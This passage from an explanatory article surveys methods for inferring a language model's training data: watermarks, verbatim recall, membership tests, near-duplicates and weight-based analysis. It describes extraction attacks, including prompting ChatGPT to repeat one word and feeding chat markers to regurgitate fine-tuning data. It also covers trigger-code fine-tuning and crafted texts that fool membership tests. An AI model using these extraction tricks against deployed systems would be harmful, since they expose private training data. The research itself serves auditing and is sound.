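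Fernandez and colleagues also found that some word combinations are so common that an unlucky key makes ordinary prose look marked. To avoid this, they tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one whose p-values were closest to what chance would produce. An owner who does this must choose the key before publishing, since choosing it after testing the accused model would invalidate the p-value.

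#### The share of text that must carry the mark

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, some of them from a watermarked model. A tester with the fine-tuned model's weights but not the marked training texts could detect the watermark, with a p-value below $10^{-5}$, when 5% of the data carried it. A tester who could only read the model's answers needed about 10%. If the tester had the marked texts, 1% was enough, with or without the weights. Further fine-tuning on unmarked human writing weakened the evidence but did not remove it. In a model trained on 10% marked text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.

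These shares apply to fine-tuning with three passes over the data. Five percent of the fine-tuning data was 700,000 tokens, but 5% of the 22 trillion tokens used for most of the K2 models would be 1.1 trillion, far more than any publisher owns. A smaller share might be enough in pre-training, since a tester can score more predictions, but this experiment gives no figure for it.

Watermarking also requires an owner to let a language model rewrite the work. Fernandez and colleagues found that this left a detectable mark in books and Wikipedia articles while preserving their meaning well. It worked less well on computer code, which must still run after the rewrite, limiting the choice of tokens. Few novelists would accept having their books reworded, but benchmark makers might for their questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies the method to benchmarks,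 counting the green tokens that a model predicts as it processes the questions.

### Verbatim recall

Canaries and watermarks don't help with documents that are already public, but a model's verbatim recall of such a document can still show that it was trained on it. If a model given a short opening produces the next 50 tokens of a novel exactly, coincidence is a very poor explanation. A model that never saw the passage and gave each correct token a probability of 0.2, on average, would produce all 50 about once in $10^{35}$ attempts. Even at an average of 0.5 per token, it would succeed about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

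The passage has to be unpredictable for this argument to work. Any model will continue "1 2 3 4" correctly, and any model can repeat text that the prompt already contains. Zhang and colleagues express the idea as a rough limit on the false-positive rate:

$$\text{false-positive rate}\lesssim\frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible continuations}}$$

The limit assumes that the plausible continuations are about equally likely, and nobody can count them. But the opening of a news report has so many possible 50-token continuations that the ratio would stay tiny even with thousands of prompts.

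#### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models for recall across the full text of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training.

1. Take 100 tokens from a book and split them into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation.
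2. Multiply the model's probabilities for the tokens of the continuation to get the chance that it would produce exactly that text.
3. Count the continuation as memorised if this chance is at least 0.1%.
4. Move ten characters further into the book and repeat.

The result is the book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one memorised continuation. The 0.1% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because reaching it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

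Cooper and colleagues checked for false positives with four books published after the Llama 3.1 models finished training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of the books, all of the roughly 62,000 passages fell below it by a factor of more than a trillion. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model recalled only a few famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which it had presumably learned from other sources. Reciting a quotation is therefore evidence that a model was trained on the quotation, but not that it was trained on a particular book containing it.

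Coverage varied widely between books and between models. All three models in the table were trained on Books3, which contains both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The table counts only continuations that the model had at least the stated chance of producing.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
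|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter*. Given the first few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book. Yet it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average, so the average is a poor guide to any particular book. Models of similar size also differed widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model.

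A model may have been trained on a book even if it reproduces none of it. Kadrey was a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta, and his novel was in the Llama training data, but recall alone would have provided almost no evidence of this. For both large Llama models in the table, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. If more than half of the books a model was trained on show almost no recall, finding almost none for a particular book can at most halve the odds that it was in the training data. Coverage also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

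Recall can help show in court what a developer trained on, and it can also bear on whether the model is itself a copy of a work it can recite, a question Lemley and Cooper (2026) discuss in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its answers, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in dispute. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only when the work is straightforward to extract from the model. On that view, the same model could be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, even though its developer trained it on both. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases.

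#### Completing a text after its deletion

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) object to using recall as evidence. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document and gave the model the first 25. For 151,598 of these sequences, it produced the other 25 tokens exactly. They deleted those 151,598 sequences wherever they occurred in the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

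The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues then deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and trained another model from scratch. This model completed about 1%. The percentages were similar for models of other sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Near-copies left in the training data explain most of these completions. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the deleted sequences that models still completed, and found near-copies of every one. A quotation with different punctuation, for instance, could remain after the exact text was deleted. After the stricter deletion, the sequences that models still completed were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. No model appeared to have composed an unfamiliar passage that happened to match a deleted one.

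The 40% is a share of the texts that the first model had already memorised, not a false-positive rate, and these texts are far from typical. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, in which many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, unlike an ordinary page of a little-known novel. Liu's slides for a talk on the work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), include a draft passage that still calls completion strong evidence of membership. The objection mainly limits what an accuser can claim. A model that reproduces a long, unpredictable text was almost certainly trained on some version of it, but perhaps not on the accuser's own file.

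In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on heavily altered versions of recent texts. These versions shared no long run of tokens with the originals, yet some of the models completed the originals word for word. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a search had found no matching passages, even though its model had learned the text from its training data.

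## Why these tests need a candidate document

Every test described so far starts from something the tester already holds. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, define a membership test as a function of two inputs, a text $x$ and a model's weights $\theta$. The test flags the text if its score reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$T(x,\theta)\ge\gamma$$

Without the Inverkell sentence, for example, a tester has no tokens whose probabilities to look up.

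These tests need a candidate document regardless of how much access they have to the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that uses only generated text, but it still prompts the model with the opening of a candidate and compares the output with the rest. The paper defines the task as finding $C\cap D$, the texts in both a candidate set $C$ and the training data $D$, so even a perfectly accurate test cannot return a training document outside $C$.

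| Test | What the tester must hold |
|---|---|
| Loss, Min-K% and similar scores | The document |
| Reference ratio, LiRA | The document and one or more models that did not see it |
| Dataset inference | Texts from the collection and comparable unseen texts |
| Order test, quizzes, CoDeC | The benchmark's items |
| ConStat | The benchmark and a second version of it |
| Canary | The planted string and a record of how the author drew it |
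| Watermark | The secret key, and preferably the marked texts |
| Verbatim recall | The document, to compare with the output |

There are too many possible texts for a tester to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens. Searching for the texts with the lowest loss would not help either, because it would mostly find counting sequences and repeated phrases, which a model predicts well whether or not it trained on them.

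### Extraction without a candidate

Untargeted extraction is a partial exception. The tester lets the model generate text freely and then looks for training data in the output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known case, in which researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model sometimes switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200.

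The researchers still had to find out which outputs were copies. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they searched nine terabytes of web text that other developers had used. They also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, while the nine-terabyte collection contained only 70. A random 200-gigabyte part of that collection would have revealed less than a fifth of what they found with the full collection. The amount of extracted data they measured therefore depended heavily on the text they had to compare the outputs with.

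An output with no match could be invented or could come from a document missing from the comparison collection. When outputs appeared to contain personal details, the researchers confirmed them 85.8% of the time. The rest may have been made-up names and numbers, or real ones from pages the researchers did not have. Some outputs can be checked another way. If a model generates a web address containing a long random code and the address works, the model is very unlikely to have produced it by chance.

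The researchers also used how often the same passages recurred to estimate how much text they had not yet extracted. They put the total at 1.5 million or more distinct 50-token sequences, and thought the true figure was probably far higher. The estimate covers unseen text without needing a candidate document, but it is only a count, and it includes only sequences that appear in the comparison collection.

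#### Extracting post-training data

More recent work applies the idea to post-training. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's, and developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn. The model generated a user's question and often an answer. They repeated this a million times and searched the 939,000 published examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning for the closest match to each output.

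Barbero and colleagues measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In one case, the model generated a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same problem and worked solution as a training example, but with different wrong answers. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that character-by-character comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

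That estimate depends on their embedding threshold of 0.95, which they chose by reading examples. Even when they prompted the model with only a start-of-document marker, its outputs had an average similarity of 0.857 to their closest training example, compared with 0.892 when they used the full opening. Schoolbook questions resemble each other, so some outputs may pass the threshold by coincidence. Running the same search on a comparable set of questions that the developer had not used would show how often this happens.

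The method also recovered data from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with public training data, reproduced one of its training questions word for word. It also assigned many of the training questions a higher probability than the base model did, so the loss on a prompt can sometimes be evidence that the prompt was used in reinforcement learning.

Barbero and colleagues could confirm these matches only because the developers had published the data. They also prompted Qwen2.5 7B, whose post-training data is secret, and it generated a plausible question about a Python error. They could conclude only that the question resembled possible training data. The method does not work directly on closed models, because the company inserts the markers and users cannot control them.

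Someone who only wants to use extracted data has less need to confirm that it was in the training set. Barbero and colleagues trained a new model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and on most of eight benchmarks it scored about as well as a model trained on the original data. Extracted text can therefore preserve much of a dataset's training value without showing which examples were in the dataset.

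### Documents that nobody can supply

Untargeted extraction finds only text that a model has memorised well enough to generate. To test for anything else, a tester needs the document, and outside testers are unlikely to have some kinds of training data. A developer may train on its customers' private messages, on web pages that have since disappeared, or on synthetic text that it generated and never published. A tester could generate similar synthetic text with the same model, but would then be testing different documents. The tester may also not know that a document exists.

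The need for a candidate document makes it very hard to check a claim such as "this model never saw anything about nerve agents". Confirming that one text on the subject was in the training data would disprove the claim, but no number of negative results would prove it, because it covers every text on the subject, including texts the auditor has never heard of.

Suppose there are a million texts about nerve agents, and an auditor draws 10,000 of them at random. Suppose also that the auditor has a perfect test, and it finds no members. If a share $a$ of all the texts were members, the chance of this result would be

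$$(1-a)^{10{,}000}$$

This equals 5% when $a$ is 0.03%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the developer could still have used 300 of the texts. If the test caught only 3.8% of members, as in the OLMo experiment, and never gave a false positive, $a$ would be replaced by $0.038a$, and the limit on $a$ would rise to 0.79%, or about 7,900 texts.

Even these limits are too optimistic, because the auditor can only sample texts it can obtain. Private and deleted documents cannot be sampled, so the result does not cover them. PRISM, the test for showing that a developer did not use a dataset, also applies only to the dataset the tester supplies.

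Asking the model questions about nerve agents doesn't show whether it was trained on particular documents either. A correct answer suggests that it learned the fact somewhere, perhaps from a general chemistry textbook. A wrong answer or a refusal may only mean that post-training taught the model not to answer.

### Screening a million documents

An auditor with no particular document in mind could instead test every page they can download. However, most of those pages may not have been in the training data, and false positives could then outnumber true positives.

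Suppose the auditor tests a million documents, of which 1% are members. The OLMo experiment's main score caught 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the test would flag 380 of the 10,000 members and 9,900 of the 990,000 non-members, so only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

The table compares this with a pool in which half the documents are members. It also includes a stricter threshold and the standardised version of the score, using the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured.

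| Score and false-positive rate | 1% members: true flags | False flags | Precision | 50% members: true flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score, 1% | 380 | 9,900 | 4% | 19,000 | 5,000 | 79% |
| Main score, 0.1% | 19 | 990 | 2% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| Standardised score, 1% | 880 | 9,900 | 8% | 44,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Standardised score, 0.1% | 294 | 990 | 23% | 14,700 | 500 | 97% |

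If 50% of the documents are members, most flags are correct, but the main score misses 481,000 of the 500,000 members at the 1% setting. A stricter threshold lowers its precision, because true positives fall by a factor of 20 and false positives by only a factor of 10. The standardised score does better at the strict setting, but more than three-quarters of its flags would still be wrong if 1% of the documents were members. All these rates assume a near-perfect reference model.

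For 95% of the flags to be correct while still catching 380 members, the auditor could wrongly flag only 20 of the 990,000 non-members, or about one in 50,000. Certifying that rate with the control documents that Cooper and colleagues propose would take about 50,000 matched non-members.

The auditor also doesn't know how many of the documents are members, and can't reliably estimate this from the number of flags. In the first case, the test flags 1.028% of all documents. If the true false-positive rate were 1.028% instead of 1%, a pool with no members would produce just as many flags.

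Banaei and colleagues identified fewer members when members made up a smaller share of the candidates. Screening each type of document separately with the standardised score, they identified 1,265 members when half the candidates were members, 170 when a fifth were, and five when a twentieth were. Part of the drop may be due to the pools containing fewer members, but their procedure for limiting false flags also has to be stricter when members are rare.

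Screening is more useful for choosing what to investigate than for establishing which documents a developer used. If an auditor can easily check flagged documents against the developer's records, a list in which 4% of the documents were used is better than a random list in which 1% were.

### What counts as the same document

Even with a specific document to test, the tester has to decide what counts as having trained on it. Mangaokar and colleagues define a neighbourhood around each text that contains everything within a chosen distance of it. The text is a member if any training document falls inside its neighbourhood, and a non-member otherwise. If the chosen distance is zero, only an exact copy counts.

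Suppose the candidate is "The ferry to Inverkell leaves at dawn on market days", and the training data contains just one of the texts below.

| Text in the training data | Exact copy required | Five words in a row required | Same meaning required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry to Inverkell leaves at dawn on market days. | Member | Member | Member |
| The ferry to Inverkell leaves at sunrise on market days. | Non-member | Member | Member |
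| On market days, the Inverkell boat sails at first light. | Non-member | Non-member | Member |
| Le bac d'Inverkell part à l'aube les jours de marché. | Non-member | Non-member | Member |
| Inverkell has an early ferry. | Non-member | Non-member | Non-member |

If the developer trained on the French sentence, it could truthfully deny that the English one was in its data, and the author would still be right that the model had learned from a translation. The summary is a non-member under all three rules, but it would count as a member under a looser rule based on shared facts.

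Whether to match documents by wording or by meaning depends on why someone is asking. An author who objects to the copying of particular sentences may care about wording. For a patient whose medical record was in the training data, a paraphrase can reveal as much as the original. Benchmark makers also need to match by meaning, because training on reworded questions can raise scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's training data contained many items with the same meaning as benchmark questions, even though the developers had tried to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such items raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points.

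Translation can multiply these copies. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a corpus of training text translated into 36 languages. One English page containing a benchmark question could therefore become dozens of pages that an English text search would miss. The developers removed matching English pages before translation for a controlled experiment, but they did not do this for the corpus they released.

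A looser rule also makes it harder to find non-members. Almost any ordinary English page will share five consecutive words with something in trillions of tokens, so the middle rule would count nearly every page as a member. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports that some repeated passages have more near-copies than exact copies in large datasets, so a model can still be trained on most of the copies after the exact ones are removed.

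Most membership tests respond to wording, whatever the tester counts as a member. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the tests would classify altered copies of members as non-members even when the meaning stayed close to the original. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned models on paraphrases and found that the tests became much less accurate. But shared wording is not strictly necessary, since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues got models to complete texts that shared no long run of tokens with the models' fine-tuning data.

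Even after people agree on a rule for membership, someone can exploit cases where the test and the rule disagree. Mangaokar and colleagues designed replacements for fine-tuning texts that reversed the test's verdict on a candidate document without changing whether it was a member under the chosen rule. A disgruntled author could in principle publish a text that the rule treats as different from their novel but that makes the test flag the novel once a developer has trained on that text.

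#### Near-duplicates of news articles

The same problem arises naturally with news articles, because many sites publish slightly different versions of one agency report. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on different selections of such articles. They calibrated LiRA in the usual way, with reference models trained on neither the candidate nor any near-duplicate, and set the false-positive rate to 1%. When they trained on a candidate's near-duplicates but not the candidate itself, LiRA flagged the candidate as training data 99.7% of the time.

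A simpler loss threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 5%, flagged 88% of these absent articles but only 1.2% of absent articles without near-duplicates. When the researchers replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original, the threshold flagged 10%. Even with close duplicates removed before training, the less similar versions that remained caused false positives more than 90% of the time.

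The overall false-positive rate depends on the share $\pi$ of non-members that have a near-duplicate in the training data:

$$\text{FPR}=(1-\pi)\times 1\%+\pi\times 99.7\%$$

If a tenth of non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data, the false-positive rate is 10.9% instead of 1%. These models were much easier to test than a commercial model, since LiRA identified members almost perfectly when there were no near-duplicates. In pre-training, one near-duplicate would probably leave too faint a trace to cause so many false positives, but the candidate itself would leave a faint trace too. A flag multiplied the odds of membership by about 62 when there were no near-duplicates, but left the odds unchanged when there were. That change is therefore more informative than the 99.7% false-positive rate.

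Almost all of these flags are errors under the exact-copy rule, but they are correct under a rule that includes near-duplicates. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors state which rule they use, and that they not say whether a model was trained on an exact document unless they can rule out near-duplicates. Auditors can still report that the model saw some version of the text, which the scores detected with an AUC of 0.98.

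An auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on an exact article, rather than a near-duplicate, can train reference models on the near-duplicates, but has to find them first. In one experiment, each article had eight near-duplicates and the intended false-positive rate was 5%. The actual rate was 70% when the auditor had found one of the eight, 19% with two and 6% with four. Some near-duplicates of a ten-year-old news report may have been on sites that no longer exist.

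## Inferring training data from the weights alone

An auditor who lacks the training documents may still have the model's weights, which every open release includes. Training determined all of these weights, so they might reveal something about the data the developer used, even without a list of candidate documents. A weight-only method tries to extract this information without training records or the training documents. The white-box scores described earlier also use the weights, but only to judge a document that the tester supplies.

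Researchers give different reasons for starting from the weights. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, object that membership inference judges one sample at a time and so cannot show the overall composition of the training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, notes that membership inference on language models often barely beats chance, but says the purpose of the work is to audit shared models. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, give as their reason that developers publish weights without data, and do not mention membership tests.

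### Finding texts with the same effect on the weights

Developers often release a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows how fine-tuning changed each weight. Morris and colleagues search a public corpus for texts that would change the weights in the same way.

For any text, a program can compute the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight that shows how the loss would respond to a small increase in that weight. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_f$ for the fine-tuned model's, the match between a text $x$ and the change in weights is

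$$\text{match}(x)=-\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

A large positive value means that a training step on the text would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. The method, called SELECT, has four steps.

1. Collect a search corpus. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, have it label every text.
2. Compute each text's gradient for the model's last layer only, and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the matches.
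3. Repeat this at several points on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights, because a text's gradient changes as training proceeds.
4. Choose texts one at a time, always adding the one that brings the combined push of the chosen texts closest to the actual change.

The last step keeps the method from choosing the same kind of text over and over. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (4, 3). Texts A and B would each push the weights by (2, 1), and text C would push them by (0, 1). Judged by the cosine of the angle with the actual change, which is 1 for a perfect match, A and B score 0.984 and C scores 0.6. But A and B together push by (4, 2), which still scores 0.984, while A and C together push by (2, 2), which scores 0.990. The method would therefore choose C after A. (The paper's formula for a set of texts simply adds up their matches,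 which would favour A and B, so the program presumably compares directions as in this example.)

#### Retraining on the selected texts

Morris and colleagues tested the method by training a new model on the texts it selected. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 10,000 examples from a labelled dataset such as AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those.

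| Training data | AG News (4 topics) | DBPedia (14 categories) | IMDB (positive or negative review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Passages with the best individual matches | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Passages chosen by SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Original data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model labeled the random passages too, so the gain from 65.6% to 80.1% on AG News came from the selection of passages. The change in weights therefore contains usable information about the fine-tuning data.

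But the search corpus contained none of the fine-tuning data, so every passage SELECT chose was a non-member. SELECT returns as many texts as the user asks for, whether or not the developer trained on any of them, so selection is no evidence that a text was a member.

A model retrained on the selected texts can score well even if those texts came from a different source than the original training data. When Morris and colleagues varied the search corpus, Wikipedia passages gave an accuracy of 79.2% on AG News, almost as high as the 81.8% from real AG News stories. A corpus of film reviews gave only 36.3%, so the method depends on searching a corpus that contains suitable texts.

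In a second test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on web documents. For the three-billion-parameter model, retraining on random texts gave a perplexity of 3.31, compared with 2.30 for texts chosen by SELECT and 2.01 for the original data. Yet the texts SELECT chose were hardly closer in meaning to the original data than random texts, with average embedding distances of 1.329 and 1.331. In a separate check, replacing the selected texts with true training examples reduced that distance to 0.685.

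On the smaller Llama model, a much simpler method, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity, did nearly as well as SELECT. It scored 2.63 after retraining, against 2.61 for SELECT, so comparing the two sets of weights added very little.

Morris and colleagues also mixed the true fine-tuning data into the search corpus, where it made up between 10% and 90% of the texts. As that share rose, accuracy increased and the selected texts became more similar to the true data. They suggest that an adversary might locate leaked training data this way. However, even a random selection would contain more true data as the share rose, and they don't report how many of the selected texts came from the true data. An accuser would need that number to know the method's precision.

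SELECT requires the searcher to have the base model and to know roughly how the developer fine-tuned it, including the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). The choice of optimiser mattered little. Across nine combinations of optimisers for the original model and the retrained one, perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, while random selection never did better than 3.39. Morris and colleagues tested only models they had fine-tuned themselves, though they mention DeepSeek-R1 as a model whose fine-tuning data people have speculated about.

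### Estimating shares of the training data

An auditor may be able to contradict a developer's claim without identifying individual texts, for example by finding that 30% of the fine-tuning data was computer code or that none of it was medical. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published WARP, which estimates the share of the fine-tuning data that comes from each domain, such as news or code.

1. Blend the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions. These blends stand in for the checkpoints that the developer saved during fine-tuning but did not publish.
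2. Collect 2,500 examples, with the same number from each domain. For each blend, measure how strongly a training step on each example would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model.
3. Rescale these scores within each blend and average them by domain. The result is a table with one row per domain and one column per blend.
4. Convert the table into shares that add up to 100%.

With $\tilde\theta$ for the blended weights, the score in the second step is

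$$m(x)=\frac{-\nabla\ell(x;\tilde\theta)\cdot(\theta_f-\tilde\theta)}{\lVert\theta_f-\tilde\theta\rVert}$$

This score is SELECT's match, computed at the blend and divided by the remaining distance to the fine-tuned model. Examples from a domain that made up much of the fine-tuning data should score higher on average.

There are two ways to do the last step. The simpler way is to average each row and apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares. The other is to train a small neural network on models that the auditor has fine-tuned on known mixtures.

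Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, and on the smallest GPT-2. For each of four datasets they fine-tuned 40 copies of each model on different mixtures. They measured the mean absolute error, which for $K$ domains with true shares $\pi_k$ and estimated shares $\hat\pi_k$ is

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\hat\pi_k-\pi_k\right|$$

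| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all domains | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership scores, totalled by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a neural network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

An invented mixture shows what such errors could mean for an auditor.

| Domain | True share | Estimate with an error of 0.046 | Estimate with an error of 0.104 |
|---|---|---|---|
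| News | 60% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| Code | 25% | 28.0% | 34.8% |
| Medicine | 10% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Fiction | 5% | 11.2% | 16.0% |

In the middle column, the four estimates are off by 8, 3, 1.2 and 6.2 percentage points, an average of 4.6. Both sets of estimates correctly rank news first and code second, and both are more accurate than a guess of equal shares, which would have an error of 0.175. But both wrongly rank fiction above medicine, and the last column more than triples fiction's share. An auditor could learn which domain dominated, but not whether the developer had used a small amount of fiction. The softmax function never gives a share of exactly zero, so WARP cannot report that a domain was absent.

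WARP also cannot detect a domain that the auditor left off the list. If the developer had fine-tuned the model entirely on legal contracts, WARP would still divide 100% among news, code, medicine and fiction. The auditor therefore still needs a list of candidate domains, although this is much easier to draw up than a list of documents.

The comparison with membership inference is closer than the averages suggest. Totalling membership scores by domain beat every version of WARP on two of the four datasets for BERT and on two for GPT-2. This baseline benefited from a threshold that Huang and colleagues set to maximise detection accuracy, which requires labels an outsider would lack. WARP's neural network also benefited from training on 32 models with known mixtures of the same data, and an auditor could produce such models only with access to the source of the fine-tuning data. Without the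 network, WARP did worse than the membership baseline on BERT and only slightly better on GPT-2.

The "domains" were also simpler than those in a real training mixture. They were the classes of a single labelled dataset, such as news topics or review ratings. If the models learned to predict these classes, an uneven mixture would also make them predict the common classes too often, and an auditor might detect that without looking at the weights. Huang and colleagues leave large language models, which are trained in several stages on dozens of domains, to future work.

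### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

The best-supported way to find out what a model was fine-tuned on, without a list of candidates, compares activations instead of weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the base model's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over the texts.

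They then interpret this average difference in two ways. First, they find the vocabulary tokens it most resembles, which included "stocks", "investments" and "high" for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Second, they add a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's hidden states while it answers ordinary questions, which makes its answers resemble the fine-tuning data. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe.

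Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5, let it ask both models five questions, and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. Across 33 fine-tuned models with one to 32 billion parameters, GPT-5 identified the broad subject or behaviour for 91% and got most of the details right for 30%. When it could only chat with the models, it identified the broad subject or behaviour for 39%, even with 50 questions, and got most of the details right for 1%.

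These models were easy cases because each had a narrow purpose. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes even when it processes unrelated text. To check this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the hidden states. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better.

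A model trained on varied data has no such shortcut. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no detectable trace. Mixing in one unrelated web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. A developer could probably hide the subject this way with little effort, although in some of these experiments the model also learned the intended facts less well.

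#### Having the model describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it. They use adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the base model unchanged. Most adapters in this line of work are a type called LoRA.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic whenever the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter that can be added to any of these copies to make it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the answers from 100 copies left out of the adapter's training scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the copies 20 ordinary questions, without the code or the adapter,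 gave a score of 1.38.

The method can also recover more than a topic. In another experiment, each copy trained on 100 invented news stories that elaborated on one headline without repeating it. The extra adapter reproduced the gist of the headline with a score of 4.22. None of the other methods comes as close to recovering the content of particular documents, but this one recovers only what the 100 stories had in common.

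An auditor would have to know in advance what kind of fine-tuning to look for. On a scale where 1 is the lowest score, an adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. The method also never recovered the secret code in 100 attempts, even when trained for that task.

#### Sorting adapters by subject

Rane's experiment suggests that having the weights may offer little advantage over reading a model's answers. Rane fine-tuned 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose. A simple classifier then predicted the domain of adapters trained on a dataset excluded from the classifier's own training. Its accuracy was 42% using measurements of the weights, 61% using activations and 64% using generated text, compared with 20% for random guessing.

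The result for the weights alone may be due to chance. The two adapters trained on each dataset are not independent evidence, and the 95% confidence interval that accounts for this runs from 19% to 64%. Rane suspects that the measurements discarded too much information, since they recorded the size of each change in the weights but not its direction.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the directions. A LoRA adapter stores the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two smaller matrices. Doubling $B$ while halving $A$ leaves the product the same, so two files can contain entirely different numbers and describe the same change. *W2T* therefore converts every adapter to a standard form before a neural network learns to predict attributes of the adapter's training data.

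This worked well for image generators trained on photographs of faces, with an AUC of 0.90 for attributes such as facial features. The AUC was 0.74 for the traits of birds and only 0.61 for the emotions in a language model's training text. The method needs a large collection of labelled adapters for the same base model, and it can only predict attributes that those labels cover.

### Asking a language model to read the numbers

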